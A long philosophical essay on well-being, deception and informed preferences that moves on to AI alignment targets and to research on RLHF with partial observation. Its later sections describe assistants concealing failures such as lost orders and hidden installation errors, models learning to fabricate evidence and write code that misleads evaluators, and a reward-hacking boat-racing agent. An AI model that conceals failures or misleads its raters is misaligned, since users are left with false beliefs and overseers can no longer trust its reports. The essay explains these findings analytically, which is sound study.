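For a hedonist, the two businessmen had equally good lives. Crisp suggests a reason why this sounds wrong. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who care about friends, work and understanding for their own sake. We therefore get more pleasure if we make it a rule to value those things, much as a utilitarian may live by a rule against lying. Someone who has absorbed such a rule will be appalled by the deceived businessman's life even if he missed no pleasure.

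Crisp also describes R, who has all of P's achievements and virtues but enjoys none of them. It is hard to see what R gets out of her life. This supports the claim that achievements do a person no good without enjoyment, but it leaves open whether love that a person enjoys is better for him when it is real. Crisp answers that if something can add to well-being alongside enjoyment, it should be able to add some without it. That isn't obviously true, since a left shoe is worth a good deal with the right one and almost nothing alone.

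Desire theorists can easily say that the businessman did badly, because he wanted his wife to love him and she didn't. His ignorance makes no difference. They find it harder to say which desires count towards a person's well-being. Kiron recalls a classic example in which you meet a stranger on a train, wish him well and never think of him again. If he prospers, your desire is fulfilled, but most people would say you are no better off. One remedy is to count only desires about a person's own life, which would include the businessman's hopes for his marriage and exclude your wish for the stranger.

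The view that well-being is felt satisfaction, which the Internet Encyclopedia calls subjective desire-satisfactionism, leads to the same conclusion as hedonism here, because the businessman believed to the end that he had what he wanted. On this view, a person who told him the truth would harm him more than his wife did. A company that judged its product purely by users' ratings would be relying on something close to this view.

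According to Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, the honest life is better because pleasures taken in something false count for less. If false pleasures kept a tenth of their value, for example, an evening the businessman spent enjoying his wife's devotion would be worth 2 units, instead of the 20 it would be worth if she were devoted. His pleasure in his dinner would still count in full, because the dinner is real.

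This identifies his loss roughly correctly, but makes its size depend on how much he enjoyed the illusion. A gloomy man who trusted his wife but took no pleasure in the marriage would lose nothing by her pretence, because he would have no pleasure to discount. Critics also doubt that the theory is still hedonism. A review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that his adjustments abandon hedonism's original guiding idea, and Lin shares the doubt.

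### Whether an undiscovered lie can be bad for him

Hedonists can appeal to the widely shared idea that something is good or bad for a person only if it makes some difference to that person. On this view, the embezzlement wasn't bad for the businessman, because it changed his company's bank balance without changing him.

Nagel argues that people suffer when they discover a betrayal because it had been bad for them all along, and he finds this more natural than his opponents' view that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. A hedonist can reply that bad news about something we care about is painful even if it hadn't been making our own lives worse. People grieve over an earthquake abroad without supposing that their own lives had been going worse since it struck. In the same way, the businessman would be devastated because he loves his wife, whether or not her indifference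 had already lowered his well-being. This is a fair reply, though he would surely feel that the betrayal had happened to him, which nobody feels about a distant earthquake.

Nagel also argues that a misfortune need not show up in anyone's present state of mind. He imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant, with a custodian to satisfy his remaining desires. The man doesn't mind, yet most people would think that something terrible had happened to him, because they consider who he was and who he could be now. Nagel concludes that some goods and evils are relations between a person and circumstances outside his body and mind, and he counts deception and betrayal among them. The example shows that a contented person can be unfortunate, but it doesn't fully settle the businessman's case, because the injury changed the man himself, whereas the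 lies may have left the businessman as he would have been anyway.

Kagan responded to such cases by distinguishing how well off a person is from how well the person's life goes. According to Kiron, Kagan holds that only changes in a person's mental states affect how well off they are, while the quality of their life can depend on much else, including what a wife says when her husband is absent. On this view, the businessman on his deathbed is very well off, although his life has gone badly. That would explain why people feel torn about him.

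But anyone who wants to do him good must decide which of the two to promote, and Kiron raises the same question about economic policy. *Methods for Analyzing Well-Being* (2005), a blog post sympathetic to Kagan's distinction, suggests that a loving observer would wish for success in someone's life as well as in their person. If so, the businessman may have been as well off as he felt, even though a good friend would have wanted something different for him. A mental-state theory of well-being could then be true, but well-being would not be all that matters when we care about someone for his own sake.

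### Wronged without being worse off

The businessman has good grounds for complaint, whether or not the deception reduced his well-being. His partner stole from him, and his family took his affection and support under false pretences. These complaints don't depend on his ever feeling worse. Similarly, a lodger who secretly reads her landlady's diary wrongs her, even if the landlady never finds out and her life goes on as before.

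Crisp stresses that hedonism about well-being is an account of what is good for an individual and is compatible with other values, including moral ones. So a hedonist can say that the family made the man no worse off but still had no right to treat him that way. This is harder for a hedonist who is also a utilitarian and thinks that actions are wrong only because of their effects on people's happiness. She has to point to the risk of discovery, the employees who will lose their jobs when the firm collapses, or the general usefulness of a rule against lying. Those may be good reasons to condemn the family, but most of them don't explain why the businessman in particular has a grievance. Nagel has less need to separate wrong from harm, since he thinks the lies are a misfortune for the man even if he never discovers them. He even counts a broken deathbed promise as an injury to the dead.

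Fred's deception may have left Jenny better off, and Weijers thinks it may not have wronged her. But Fred decided for her what her marriage would be based on, and he hid that decision from her for the rest of her life. She could resent that without regretting the happy years. His kindness makes the lie easier to forgive, but she never agreed to it. Similarly, a company whose product keeps its users pleasantly mistaken can answer some charges of harm by showing that they never suffer, but it can't answer the complaint that it deceived them.

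### What someone who knows the truth owes him

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper discovers the thefts and, while investigating, learns about the family too. If the businessman is fifty and healthy, she has some reason to tell him on every theory. He can sack the partner, leave the marriage and look for people who like him. Even a hedonist, who would otherwise worry about spoiling a happy life, has reason to favour telling him, because the company's accounts are empty and the businessman will probably find out soon anyway.

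If the businessman has only an hour to live, most theories of well-being favour the bookkeeper staying silent, including some on which the lies have been bad for him. A desire theorist thinks his life has gone badly because his wife doesn't love him, but telling him won't make her love him. At most it would fulfil a desire to know where he stands. On truth-adjusted hedonism, telling him would replace pleasures of little value with real pain. A theory that counts knowledge as good in itself gives the bookkeeper a reason to speak, but she would have to weigh his hour of knowledge against the misery it would bring.

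A duty to tell him would therefore have to rest mainly on what he would want or what he is entitled to. MacIver (2021) discusses Susan, who is happy in a life that rests on a deception, and concludes that she would have chosen beforehand to learn the truth if she had known the consequences. Most people would probably agree, which is a problem for the view that happiness is people's driving goal. But it doesn't settle what this particular man would want, and the bookkeeper can't ask a dying man whether he would want to know that his wife had never loved him without giving the answer away.

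Her reasons to speak are stronger if he still has something to decide. If he is about to sign the will that leaves his shares to the partner, he would almost certainly stop if he knew the truth. She could tell him about the money and say nothing about his marriage. If he asks her outright whether his family was fond of him, she can decline to discuss it, but telling him that they adored him would mean that she was lying to him too.

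## The glass of petrol: what the person would want if informed

The bookkeeper's best reason for stopping the will was that the businessman wouldn't want to sign it if he knew about the thefts. Many desire theorists base their whole account of well-being on this kind of reason, counting only a person's informed preferences.

The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and External Reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the glass in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. His belief would explain why he mixed it with tonic and drank it, but Williams thought it wrong to say that he had a reason to. Now suppose the man is at a party in a friend's garage and asks his host to pass him the glass. The man wants that glass and he wants gin, and the host can't satisfy both wants.

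### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

The man wants the glass only because he thinks it contains gin. His mistake is about the means to what he wants, so giving him the glass he asked for would not get him the gin. The mistake is also easy to fix, because he will still want gin after learning that the glass contains petrol, and the host can pour him some.

Other false beliefs affect what a person wants for its own sake. Colin started learning Welsh at thirty because his father told him that his grandmother came from Bangor, when in fact she came from Hull. Six years later he sings in a Welsh choir, reads Welsh novels on the train and values the language for its own sake. He asks a language app for harder lessons. Learning the truth about his grandmother might make no difference to him, or it might spoil Welsh for him. If it did, his earlier wants wouldn't settle what he should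 do with his evenings instead, whereas someone who mistakes petrol for gin still wants gin.

Colin's case also makes "what he would want if he knew" ambiguous, because it has two conflicting answers depending on when he finds out. If he had known at thirty, he would never have opened a textbook. If he found out today, he might carry on.

### What counts as an informed preference

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the informed-preference approach to John Stuart Mill, who proposed deciding which of two things is better for a person by asking which one someone fully acquainted with both would prefer. Three later versions have been especially influential.

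- Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant information. He called this treatment "cognitive psychotherapy".
- James Griffin (1986) counted the fulfilment of informed desires, meaning desires that a person forms by appreciating the nature of what he desires.
- Peter Railton (1986) identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

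All three explain why the petrol is bad for the man. Railton's version differs in asking what an informed adviser would want for the uninformed person. This matters because an informed person's wants can be useless to someone who lacks the information. If the man knew everything, he would not want to be told what was in the glass, but he needs to be told. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives another example, of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has studied mathematics and loves proving theorems. A hard theorem would do the labourer himself no good.

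Desire theorists think that things are good for people because people want them, so it is less obvious why these theorists should correct anyone's desires at all. The philosopher David Enoch argues that they have no good reason, in their own terms, to prefer corrected desires. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in checking. In the same way, Enoch says, improving a person's desires makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for her, which the desires are supposed to track.

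Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. Someone finding out which ice cream she likes best rinses her mouth between flavours so that she tastes the ice cream and not her toothpaste. Her liking still determines which flavour is best for her. This seems right about the man in the garage. He was never drawn to petrol, so correcting him takes his own taste more seriously than obeying him would. The reply also covers things a person would like but doesn't yet want. Sobel imagines someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

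### Whether anyone could know enough

The man needs only one fact, but choosing between careers, marriages or religions takes far more, and full information may be impossible. Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 both raised this objection. Shemmer summarises it and accepts that it succeeds against the usual versions of the theory. To be fully informed about possible lives, a person would have to know what events are like for someone living each of them. To rank the lives, she would then have to occupy all those points of view at once, but some of them exclude each other. For example, a woman who has never left her island or wondered about leaving sees the evening ferry in a way that nobody who remembers thirty years in Buenos Aires can.

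The adviser could try the lives in turn and forget each before starting the next. But she would still have to compare them at the end, and her verdict could depend on her temperament as well as what she knows. If living all those lives has made her restless, for example, she will probably rate the island lower.

That leads to a second objection, that the informed self is a different person. Fumagalli quotes Don Loeb's complaint that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see how its motives could bear on the person's good. Rosati similarly argued that a person may not recognise this expert on every possible life as someone whose judgement should count for her.

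Railton's adviser is partly protected, because he makes recommendations for the actual person and needn't share her tastes. But Shemmer points out that being informed doesn't make him kind. If he wants leisure for himself and hard labour for her, we would naturally conclude that he is perverse, not that hard labour is good for her. Stipulating that he wishes her well would make the theory circular, because wishing someone well means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer also imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He now wants the actual person to convert too, and she can reasonably ask why she should.

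These are strong objections to defining well-being by what a fully informed person would want, but they are much weaker against correcting ordinary mistakes. Nobody has to sample every possible life to know that a man who wants gin doesn't want petrol. His informed self differs from him only in knowing that the glass contains petrol.

Fumagalli defends informed preferences of this ordinary kind. He distinguishes them from ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability, and which he rejects as untenable. Informed preferences require only accurate information about the options, careful judgement and reasonable consistency. All of these come in degrees, and how much a person must know can vary with the choice.

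Critics object that this still assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Fumagalli answers with a test from the economist Douglas Bernheim, which doesn't assume one. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser, and if the chooser would have chosen differently without that error. The choice made by the man in the garage meets both conditions, at least if he could have smelled the petrol. Other critics doubt that anyone can work out what people would want if informed, because the evidence often supports several answers. Fumagalli replies that economists can usually narrow the range by using several kinds of evidence, including questions that check whether people understood their choice.

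His modest version avoids the problem of the impossible adviser, but somebody then has to decide how much information is enough. That's easy with the glass of petrol, but with Colin it's unclear whether his grandmother's birthplace is even a fact about his options, given how he now feels about the language.

### The case for keeping the desires people actually have

Some desire theorists think the corrections are unnecessary. Heathwood (2005) defends the simplest version of the theory in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, on which a person's welfare is the sum of her satisfied desires minus the sum of her frustrated ones, each weighted by its strength. He too counts only "basic" desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake.

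In Heathwood's example, which resembles Williams's, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river and doesn't know that it is polluted. Heathwood grants that drinking is bad for him but denies that this is a problem for the actual-desire theory. Suppose that the man's desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 5, and that the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 40. If he drinks, he gains 5 and loses 40, which leaves him at −35. If he stays thirsty, he is at −5. The theory therefore implies that he is better off not drinking, based only on desires he will actually have.

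Heathwood says that quenching the man's thirst is still good in itself, and bad only because of what follows. He asks us to compare the life in which the man drinks with the one in which he doesn't, up to just before the illness starts. Until then, the life in which he drinks has gone better.

The petrol is an even easier case for Heathwood, because the man in the garage doesn't get what he wants even for a moment. He wants the glass only as a means to gin, so only his desire for gin counts, and petrol doesn't satisfy it. Heathwood can therefore explain why the host shouldn't pass the glass without appealing to what the man would want if he were better informed.

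This is a good defence of actual desires as an account of what makes a life go well, but it gives little support to expressed preferences as a guide for someone trying to help. A helper has to predict which of a person's desires will end up frustrated, and that requires facts the person lacks. The host therefore reaches the same practical conclusion on Heathwood's theory as on Railton's.

The theories disagree about Colin. If learning the truth would end his love of Welsh, then on a theory that counts only informed desires, his thirty contented years in the choir may not have benefited him. On Heathwood's theory, those years go well for him, and it might even be better for him if nobody ever mentioned Hull. Colin may also have a basic desire to honour where his family came from, and those years would frustrate that desire without his noticing. But it seems harsh to say that the singing did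 him no good.

Heathwood takes a similar view of desires that come from advertising. Suppose late-night television has made someone want a vacuum-powered haircutting device. Often the desire has gone by the time the device arrives, and on Heathwood's theory, getting something benefits people only while they still want it. But if the buyer is glad to have the device and stays glad, Heathwood thinks the buyer is better off, however the desire arose. Heathwood may be right about a haircutting device, but his view is harder to accept when a more thorough method produces the desires.

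### Wants that information can't correct

*The Desire Machine*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Forrester, describes a machine that uses minor neurosurgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. Unlike Nozick's machine, it creates no illusion. She lives in the real world, where nothing disappoints her, and she soon stops trying to change anything. Hedonists and desire theorists both seem to have to say that the operation was good for her, since she has plenty of pleasure and all her desires are fulfilled. Forrester expects most readers to disagree.

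Unlike the man in the garage, she needn't be wrong about anything. Telling her more wouldn't help, because each new fact would give her something else to want. She may also have read all about the operation beforehand, like the person who willingly entered the experience machine.

An informed-preference theorist might reply that only her preferences before the operation count. Forrester points out that judging every change by a person's earlier desires makes nearly all change look like a mistake. By that standard, a girl who wanted to be an astronaut and grew up to want something else would have gone wrong. Judging by the later desires has the opposite fault because, as with the novelist and the hypnotist, it favours whichever desires are easiest to fulfil. The easiest are desires for what happens anyway, and these are the desires the machine supplies.

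Another reply is that people should change their desires only in ways that make them more coherent, and that the operation is too abrupt to count as an extension of what the woman wanted before. Forrester has three objections. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of those she had at five, yet nothing went wrong as she grew up. A tyrant's desires may be highly coherent. Even if the woman ought not to have had the operation, a desire theorist would still have to say that she is better off for having had it.

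Forrester concludes that desires can fit their objects well or badly, much as fear fits something dangerous but not a kitten. Each satisfied desire then adds to well-being its strength multiplied by its fit, which lies between 0 and 1, and a life is worth the total. If the operation gives the woman a hundred satisfied desires of strength 1 with an average fit of 0.1, they are worth 10 to her. Twenty satisfied desires of the same strength with a fit of 0.8 would be worth 16.

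This gives the answer most people want but, as Forrester acknowledges, it means that something other than what a person wants now partly determines what is good for her. The standard can still vary between individuals; dog food, for example, is worth wanting for a dog. Some of our dismay at the machine may also be a reaction to the lethargy described in the story. A woman who welcomed whatever happened and still got up early to plant beans would be much less pitiable.

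Hardship can have a milder form of the operation's effect. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives with little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than luckier people do. A night cleaner might tell a careers chatbot that she only wants to keep her shifts. She could know all about the evening courses and what they lead to, but have stopped wanting them after twenty years of rejections. Or she might like the quiet. Giving her more information wouldn't reveal which was true, though a conversation might.

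### Six things an assistant could aim at

The glass of petrol separates Gabriel's six possible targets for an artificial agent more sharply than Ruth's letter did.

| Target | What an assistant would do about the glass | Gabriel's main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Pass the petrol | People get what they literally asked for, as King Midas did |
| Expressed intentions | Pour gin, if it is clear that gin was the point | Intentions can themselves be misinformed or harmful |
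| Revealed preferences | Unclear: he is reaching for the petrol but has bought gin for years | Many different preferences fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Pour gin | Observation alone can't supply them, and informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interests or well-being | Withhold the petrol, and perhaps the gin too | What is in someone's interest can still be wrong, and people's interests conflict |
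| Values | Follow a moral principle, perhaps one that requires telling him | People disagree about which principles, and about who should choose them |

Almost nobody defends strict obedience to instructions. Gabriel mentions an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He prefers the last target, values, partly because a set of principles can combine the others, leaving people free to direct the agent within limits that protect them and everyone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to build anything with, and proposes to define them as the criteria people use when choosing, except those that are merely means to something else. Developers could at least ask users about values defined this way.

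*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, makes a fuller case against preferences as a target and treats informed preferences as a partial solution. If a person's wants change only because she learns something, a system can aim at what she would want after learning it. But wants also drift, or change because people decide to become different or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, and then the later wants are no better informed than the earlier ones. A system that serves whatever its user wants at the moment may gain from gradually shifting those wants, without telling her, towards things that are easy to supply.

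They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants and help her make hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It could put her lasting values ahead of an immediate request, and it would take other people into account. They add that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When raters compare two answers, they usually judge how helpful or truthful the answers are rather than report what they want for their own lives.

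The proposal fits the petrol case well, since no good assistant would hand over the petrol without saying anything. But people disagree about how far a good assistant should look past a request to what the person actually wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and say that society will have to settle the standards collectively. Meanwhile, AI companies have been writing their own standards.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

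Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of how it intends them to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish what a user immediately wants from the final goals behind the request, and ask the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. It should also respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life, while giving weight to her long-term flourishing.

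Askell and Carlsmith use the idea of informed preference most clearly when they discuss dependence on the model. They accept the kind of reliance "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. They also give the model a weak duty to volunteer useful information and a stronger duty not to deceive. The first duty is weak partly because people don't always want to be told. A patient exploring a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear the odds that a treatment will work, and the model may first need to find out gently what she wants to know.

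OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has substantially revised its *Model Spec* since the first version in 2024. The February 2025 version makes as many of its rules as possible easy for users to override, to "avoid being paternalistic". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. The same version lets the model push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, stated that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. By October 2025, OpenAI was describing the assistant as fundamentally a tool and aiming to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible.

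OpenAI puts the user's freedom first among its principles, while Anthropic sets flourishing beside autonomy. Under either document, though, an assistant should tell the man in the garage about the petrol. Both companies are describing what they intend, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may not always behave as they describe. Training that rewards high ratings can push an assistant away from the intended behaviour.

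### Serve it, tell him, or swap it

Critics worry that appealing to informed preferences invites paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her agreement. A company that claims to know what its users would want if they knew better has an excuse to ignore what they say. The man's host can do three things, and the charge of paternalism applies more to some of them than to others.

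The host can serve the petrol. This follows the man's words and avoids paternalism, but it respects him only in a limited sense, because he chose gin and the host knows it. The man can complain that the host let him poison himself over a misunderstanding that one word would have cleared up. A host who didn't know what was in the glass would have done him the same harm without wronging him.

The host can tell the man that it's petrol. The man then chooses for himself, now knowing what the drinks are. It's hard to see any paternalism in this, even though the host speaks up unasked and for the man's own good. The main drawbacks are the interruption and, in some cases, unwelcome news.

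The host can also wait until the man looks away and swap the glass for one with gin in it. The man then gets the drink he wanted, feels satisfied and comes to no harm. Heathwood and Railton could both approve of the result. It isn't clear that the host has deceived him in any objectionable way, either. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if he understood what was happening. The man would probably laugh and thank his host if he found out about the swap.

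After a silent swap, the man still believes that the bottle on the workbench contains gin, and he may pour the next glass for his wife. Telling him would correct the belief itself rather than just one of its effects. The swap also depends on the host being right about what the man wanted. Here the host almost certainly is, but what people want from software is often less clear. Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to order a particular child's car seat, and the agent has a record showing that the seat doesn't fit her car. Silently ordering another model may save her a lot of trouble. But the seat might be for her sister's car, and then she would receive the wrong one and might not find out until the morning of a long drive. If the agent had told her about the mismatch instead, she would have lost only ten seconds explaining that the seat was for another car.

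A company that silently corrects users' requests as a policy will make the second kind of error many times, and users won't know where to look for it. They will also find it hard to notice if the corrections begin to serve someone else. A host who pours gin in place of petrol can just as easily decide that his guest has had enough and pour him tonic water, which the guest might object to strongly if he knew. Silent swaps are easiest to defend when the person's aim is obvious, the fix is trivial and he would be told if he asked, as when an assistant corrects a misspelt street name.

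Acting on what a person would want if informed is hardest to defend when the mistake has shaped what the person wants. A language app that learned about Colin's grandmother and moved him on to the history of Hull without telling him would be choosing a new interest for him. It could tell him what it had found, though it would be reasonable to ask first whether he wanted to know.

Mill thought it permissible to seize a man who was about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. For the same reason, the host may knock the glass out of the drinker's hand if it is already at his lips, as long as the host explains himself afterwards.

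A man who asks for the glass again after hearing that it's petrol may want it to clean a paintbrush, in which case the host should pass it. If he understands what drinking it would do and still means to drink it, his preference is informed. Refusing him would then be paternalism in the full sense, but most people would still refuse. They would be much more reluctant to refuse him a fourth gin, or to withhold a resignation letter from someone who knows she has no other job to go to.

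## The assistant judged only on what its user can see

The host in the garage knew that the glass held petrol, and both Anthropic and OpenAI want an assistant in his position to tell the user. Whether an assistant learns to do so depends partly on which answers people rate highly, and people can rate only what they see. When an assistant searches the web, edits files or runs commands, the user doesn't see much of that work. The user reads a short report at the end and gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down.

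Suppose Nadia, who runs a plant nursery, asks an assistant to move her spring orders into new software. Eleven orders are missing afterwards, but the assistant reports that everything went smoothly, and she gives it top marks. Unlike Ruth, whose false belief about her job came from a recruiter, Nadia was misled by the assistant she is rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what kind of assistant such ratings produce.

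### True value and inferred value

The mathematics uses two values for anything an assistant does. The true value, G, is how good the whole course of events is by the rater's own standards. The inferred value, G_obs, is how good a rater who sees only part of it would expect it to be. It is the average true value of all the courses of events she thinks could have produced what she sees, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She overestimates what the assistant did if the inferred value is higher than the true value, and underestimates it if the inferred value is lower.

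Nadia's standards are sound. If she knew about the eleven orders, she would give the move a lower mark that reflected its true value. Her actual mark reflects the inferred value, so the difference between the two marks is the difference between her informed preference and her expressed one.

Developers who train on human feedback usually fit the preference model as if raters had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with enough comparisons, the model's scores converge to the inferred value plus a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour scores highest. Training therefore favours the assistant with the highest average inferred value, J_obs, and that assistant may not have the highest average true value, J.

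### Looking better and trying too hard to look good

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the trained assistant can compare badly with the truly best one.

- **Deceptive inflation**: raters overestimate the trained assistant more, on average, and it achieves a higher average inferred value.
- **Overjustification**: raters underestimate the trained assistant less, on average, but its average true value is lower.

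Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves raters better informed. The paper's example is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If he spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about how hard he has been working, but they have no time left to plan.

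The theorem states that if the trained assistant is not truly the best, then compared with one that is, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It relies on four assumptions:

1. The same events always leave the same visible record.
2. Raters choose between two records according to the inferred values, with the same kind of randomness as in the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Training has unlimited comparisons, ignores the fact that raters see only part of what happened, and finds the assistant with the highest average inferred value.
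4. The truly best assistant doesn't also have the highest average inferred value.

For any course of events, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals the inferred value minus the true value, because at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging gives E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J, where E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. The trained assistant has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best assistant, so its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

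This is little more than bookkeeping, and it doesn't predict how large either failure will be. A partial view doesn't always do damage, since the assistant that looks best is sometimes the best. But the theorem does show that if perfect training on a partial view produces a flawed assistant, at least some of its faults are related to how it looks to the user. Real training is far from perfect, so real assistants have plenty of ordinary faults as well.

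### An illustration with Nadia's orders

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete move with a short report is worth 8 to Nadia. If orders go missing and the assistant tells her, the result is worth 5, because she can retype them from her emails. If the assistant instead reports that all is well, the result is worth 3, because customers will turn up for plants she hasn't set aside.

Nadia rates the honest report of a loss at 5. She would rate a clean report at 8 if she fully believed it and at 3 if she knew it concealed a loss. If she thinks the probability of concealment is q, she rates the clean report at 8(1 − q) + 3q, or 8 − 5q. This is below 5 only if q exceeds 0.6, so her ratings favour concealment unless she thinks that more than 60% of clean reports conceal a loss.

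| What happens | Worth to Nadia | Her rating if q = 0.2 | Her rating if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders arrive; short report | 8 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Orders go missing; assistant tells her | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Orders go missing; short report says all is well | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| All orders arrive; long report proves it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Training would pick the assistant that conceals losses even if her suspicion were exactly right. Suppose one move in five loses orders, and the assistant conceals every loss. One clean report in five is then false, so q should be 0.2, and she rates every report at 7. That is also what this assistant is worth to her on average (four-fifths of 8 plus a fifth of 3). An honest assistant would be worth 7.4. But if she went on suspecting clean reports as before, she would rate the honest assistant's clean reports at 7 and its admitted losses at 5, for an average of only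 6.6.

An appendix to the paper shows that this problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how each assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because average inferred value would then equal average true value. Nadia would trust the honest assistant's clean reports completely and rate them at 8, and the honest assistant would win. But someone comparing two reports on a screen doesn't know how the assistants that wrote them usually behave.

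If Nadia becomes much more suspicious, she creates the opposite problem. At q = 0.7, concealment no longer raises the assistant's rating, but a complete move with a short report is also rated only 4.5. The assistant can get a higher rating through overjustification, in this case by attaching forty pages that check every new order against the old one. Dealing with those pages lowers the value of the move from 8 to 6, but she rates it at 6 because she can see that nothing is missing. If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, her ratings favour both failures, with overjustification when the move goes well and concealment behind a cheerful short note when it doesn't.

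Lang and colleagues give similar examples with software installation. In one, an agent can add code to a command that hides any error message. A rater who finds nothing in the log can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it. A failed installation carries a penalty of 5, and hiding the failure adds a further penalty of r. Training favours hiding as long as the rater, seeing an empty log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), which is one half if r is 5. In another example, successful installations normally leave no message. Training with a distrustful rater produces an agent that prints long logs nobody wants, while training with a very trusting one produces an agent that skips the installation. When the researchers trained simulated agents on these tasks, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the first example and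 nearly always did so in the second.

### A deceived user without a deceiver

The businessman's wife knew that she didn't love him and deliberately hid it from him. Nadia could be misled without anyone planning it. The developers may have wanted an honest assistant, and the raters may have marked every report sincerely. The assistant doesn't need to have intentions either. It is enough that people give high ratings to reports that leave out bad news, and that training then makes such reports more common.

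Lang and colleagues therefore define deception without mentioning intention, as regularly producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Askell and Carlsmith's definition, in Anthropic's constitution, requires an attempt to create false beliefs. The assistant might not have deceived Nadia in that sense, though she is just as wrong about her orders.

Her case also differs from an innocent mix-up, like the one that left a plant breeder believing that her wheat had fed a province. A warehouse that muddles its labels is as likely to disappoint people as to please them, whereas training on ratings favours errors that please. Another of the paper's examples shows that an assistant may also learn to hide bad luck and spend effort revealing good luck, even when the luck is outside its control.

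Whether anyone has wronged Nadia depends mostly on what the assistant's developer knew. Suppose a building firm pays its fitters according to how satisfied homeowners are on the day, and never checks behind the plasterboard. The manager doesn't tell anyone to leave out the insulation, but if he knows that homeowners can't see it and that fitters save time by skipping it, a family with a cold house can fairly blame him. A developer who trains on users' ratings, knowing how little of the work users can see, is in much the same position. Nadia's thumbs-up doesn't weaken her complaint, because she was rating the move she thought she had got.

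### More convincing without being more correct

In the theorem, raters can't see part of what happened. People can also misjudge work they can see in full if they lack time or skill, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of training on ratings.) One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

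After the models were trained, evaluators approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and by about 18 percentage points in programming. The reading model had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

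These were small models, and evaluators with more time would have caught more. The programming result also came partly from the experiment's design. The researchers had noticed that students usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Those rewards still imitate a hurried reviewer fairly well, and the programs then misled real people.

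Preferences can be a poor guide even when training has not encouraged an assistant to mislead. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. People first picked which of two plans for a question they thought would help them more, then had to follow one of the two, chosen at random. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

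The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. The six preference models in the study did little better. People tended to like short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. For a question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, they preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his major films. That search led several of them to the wrong page.

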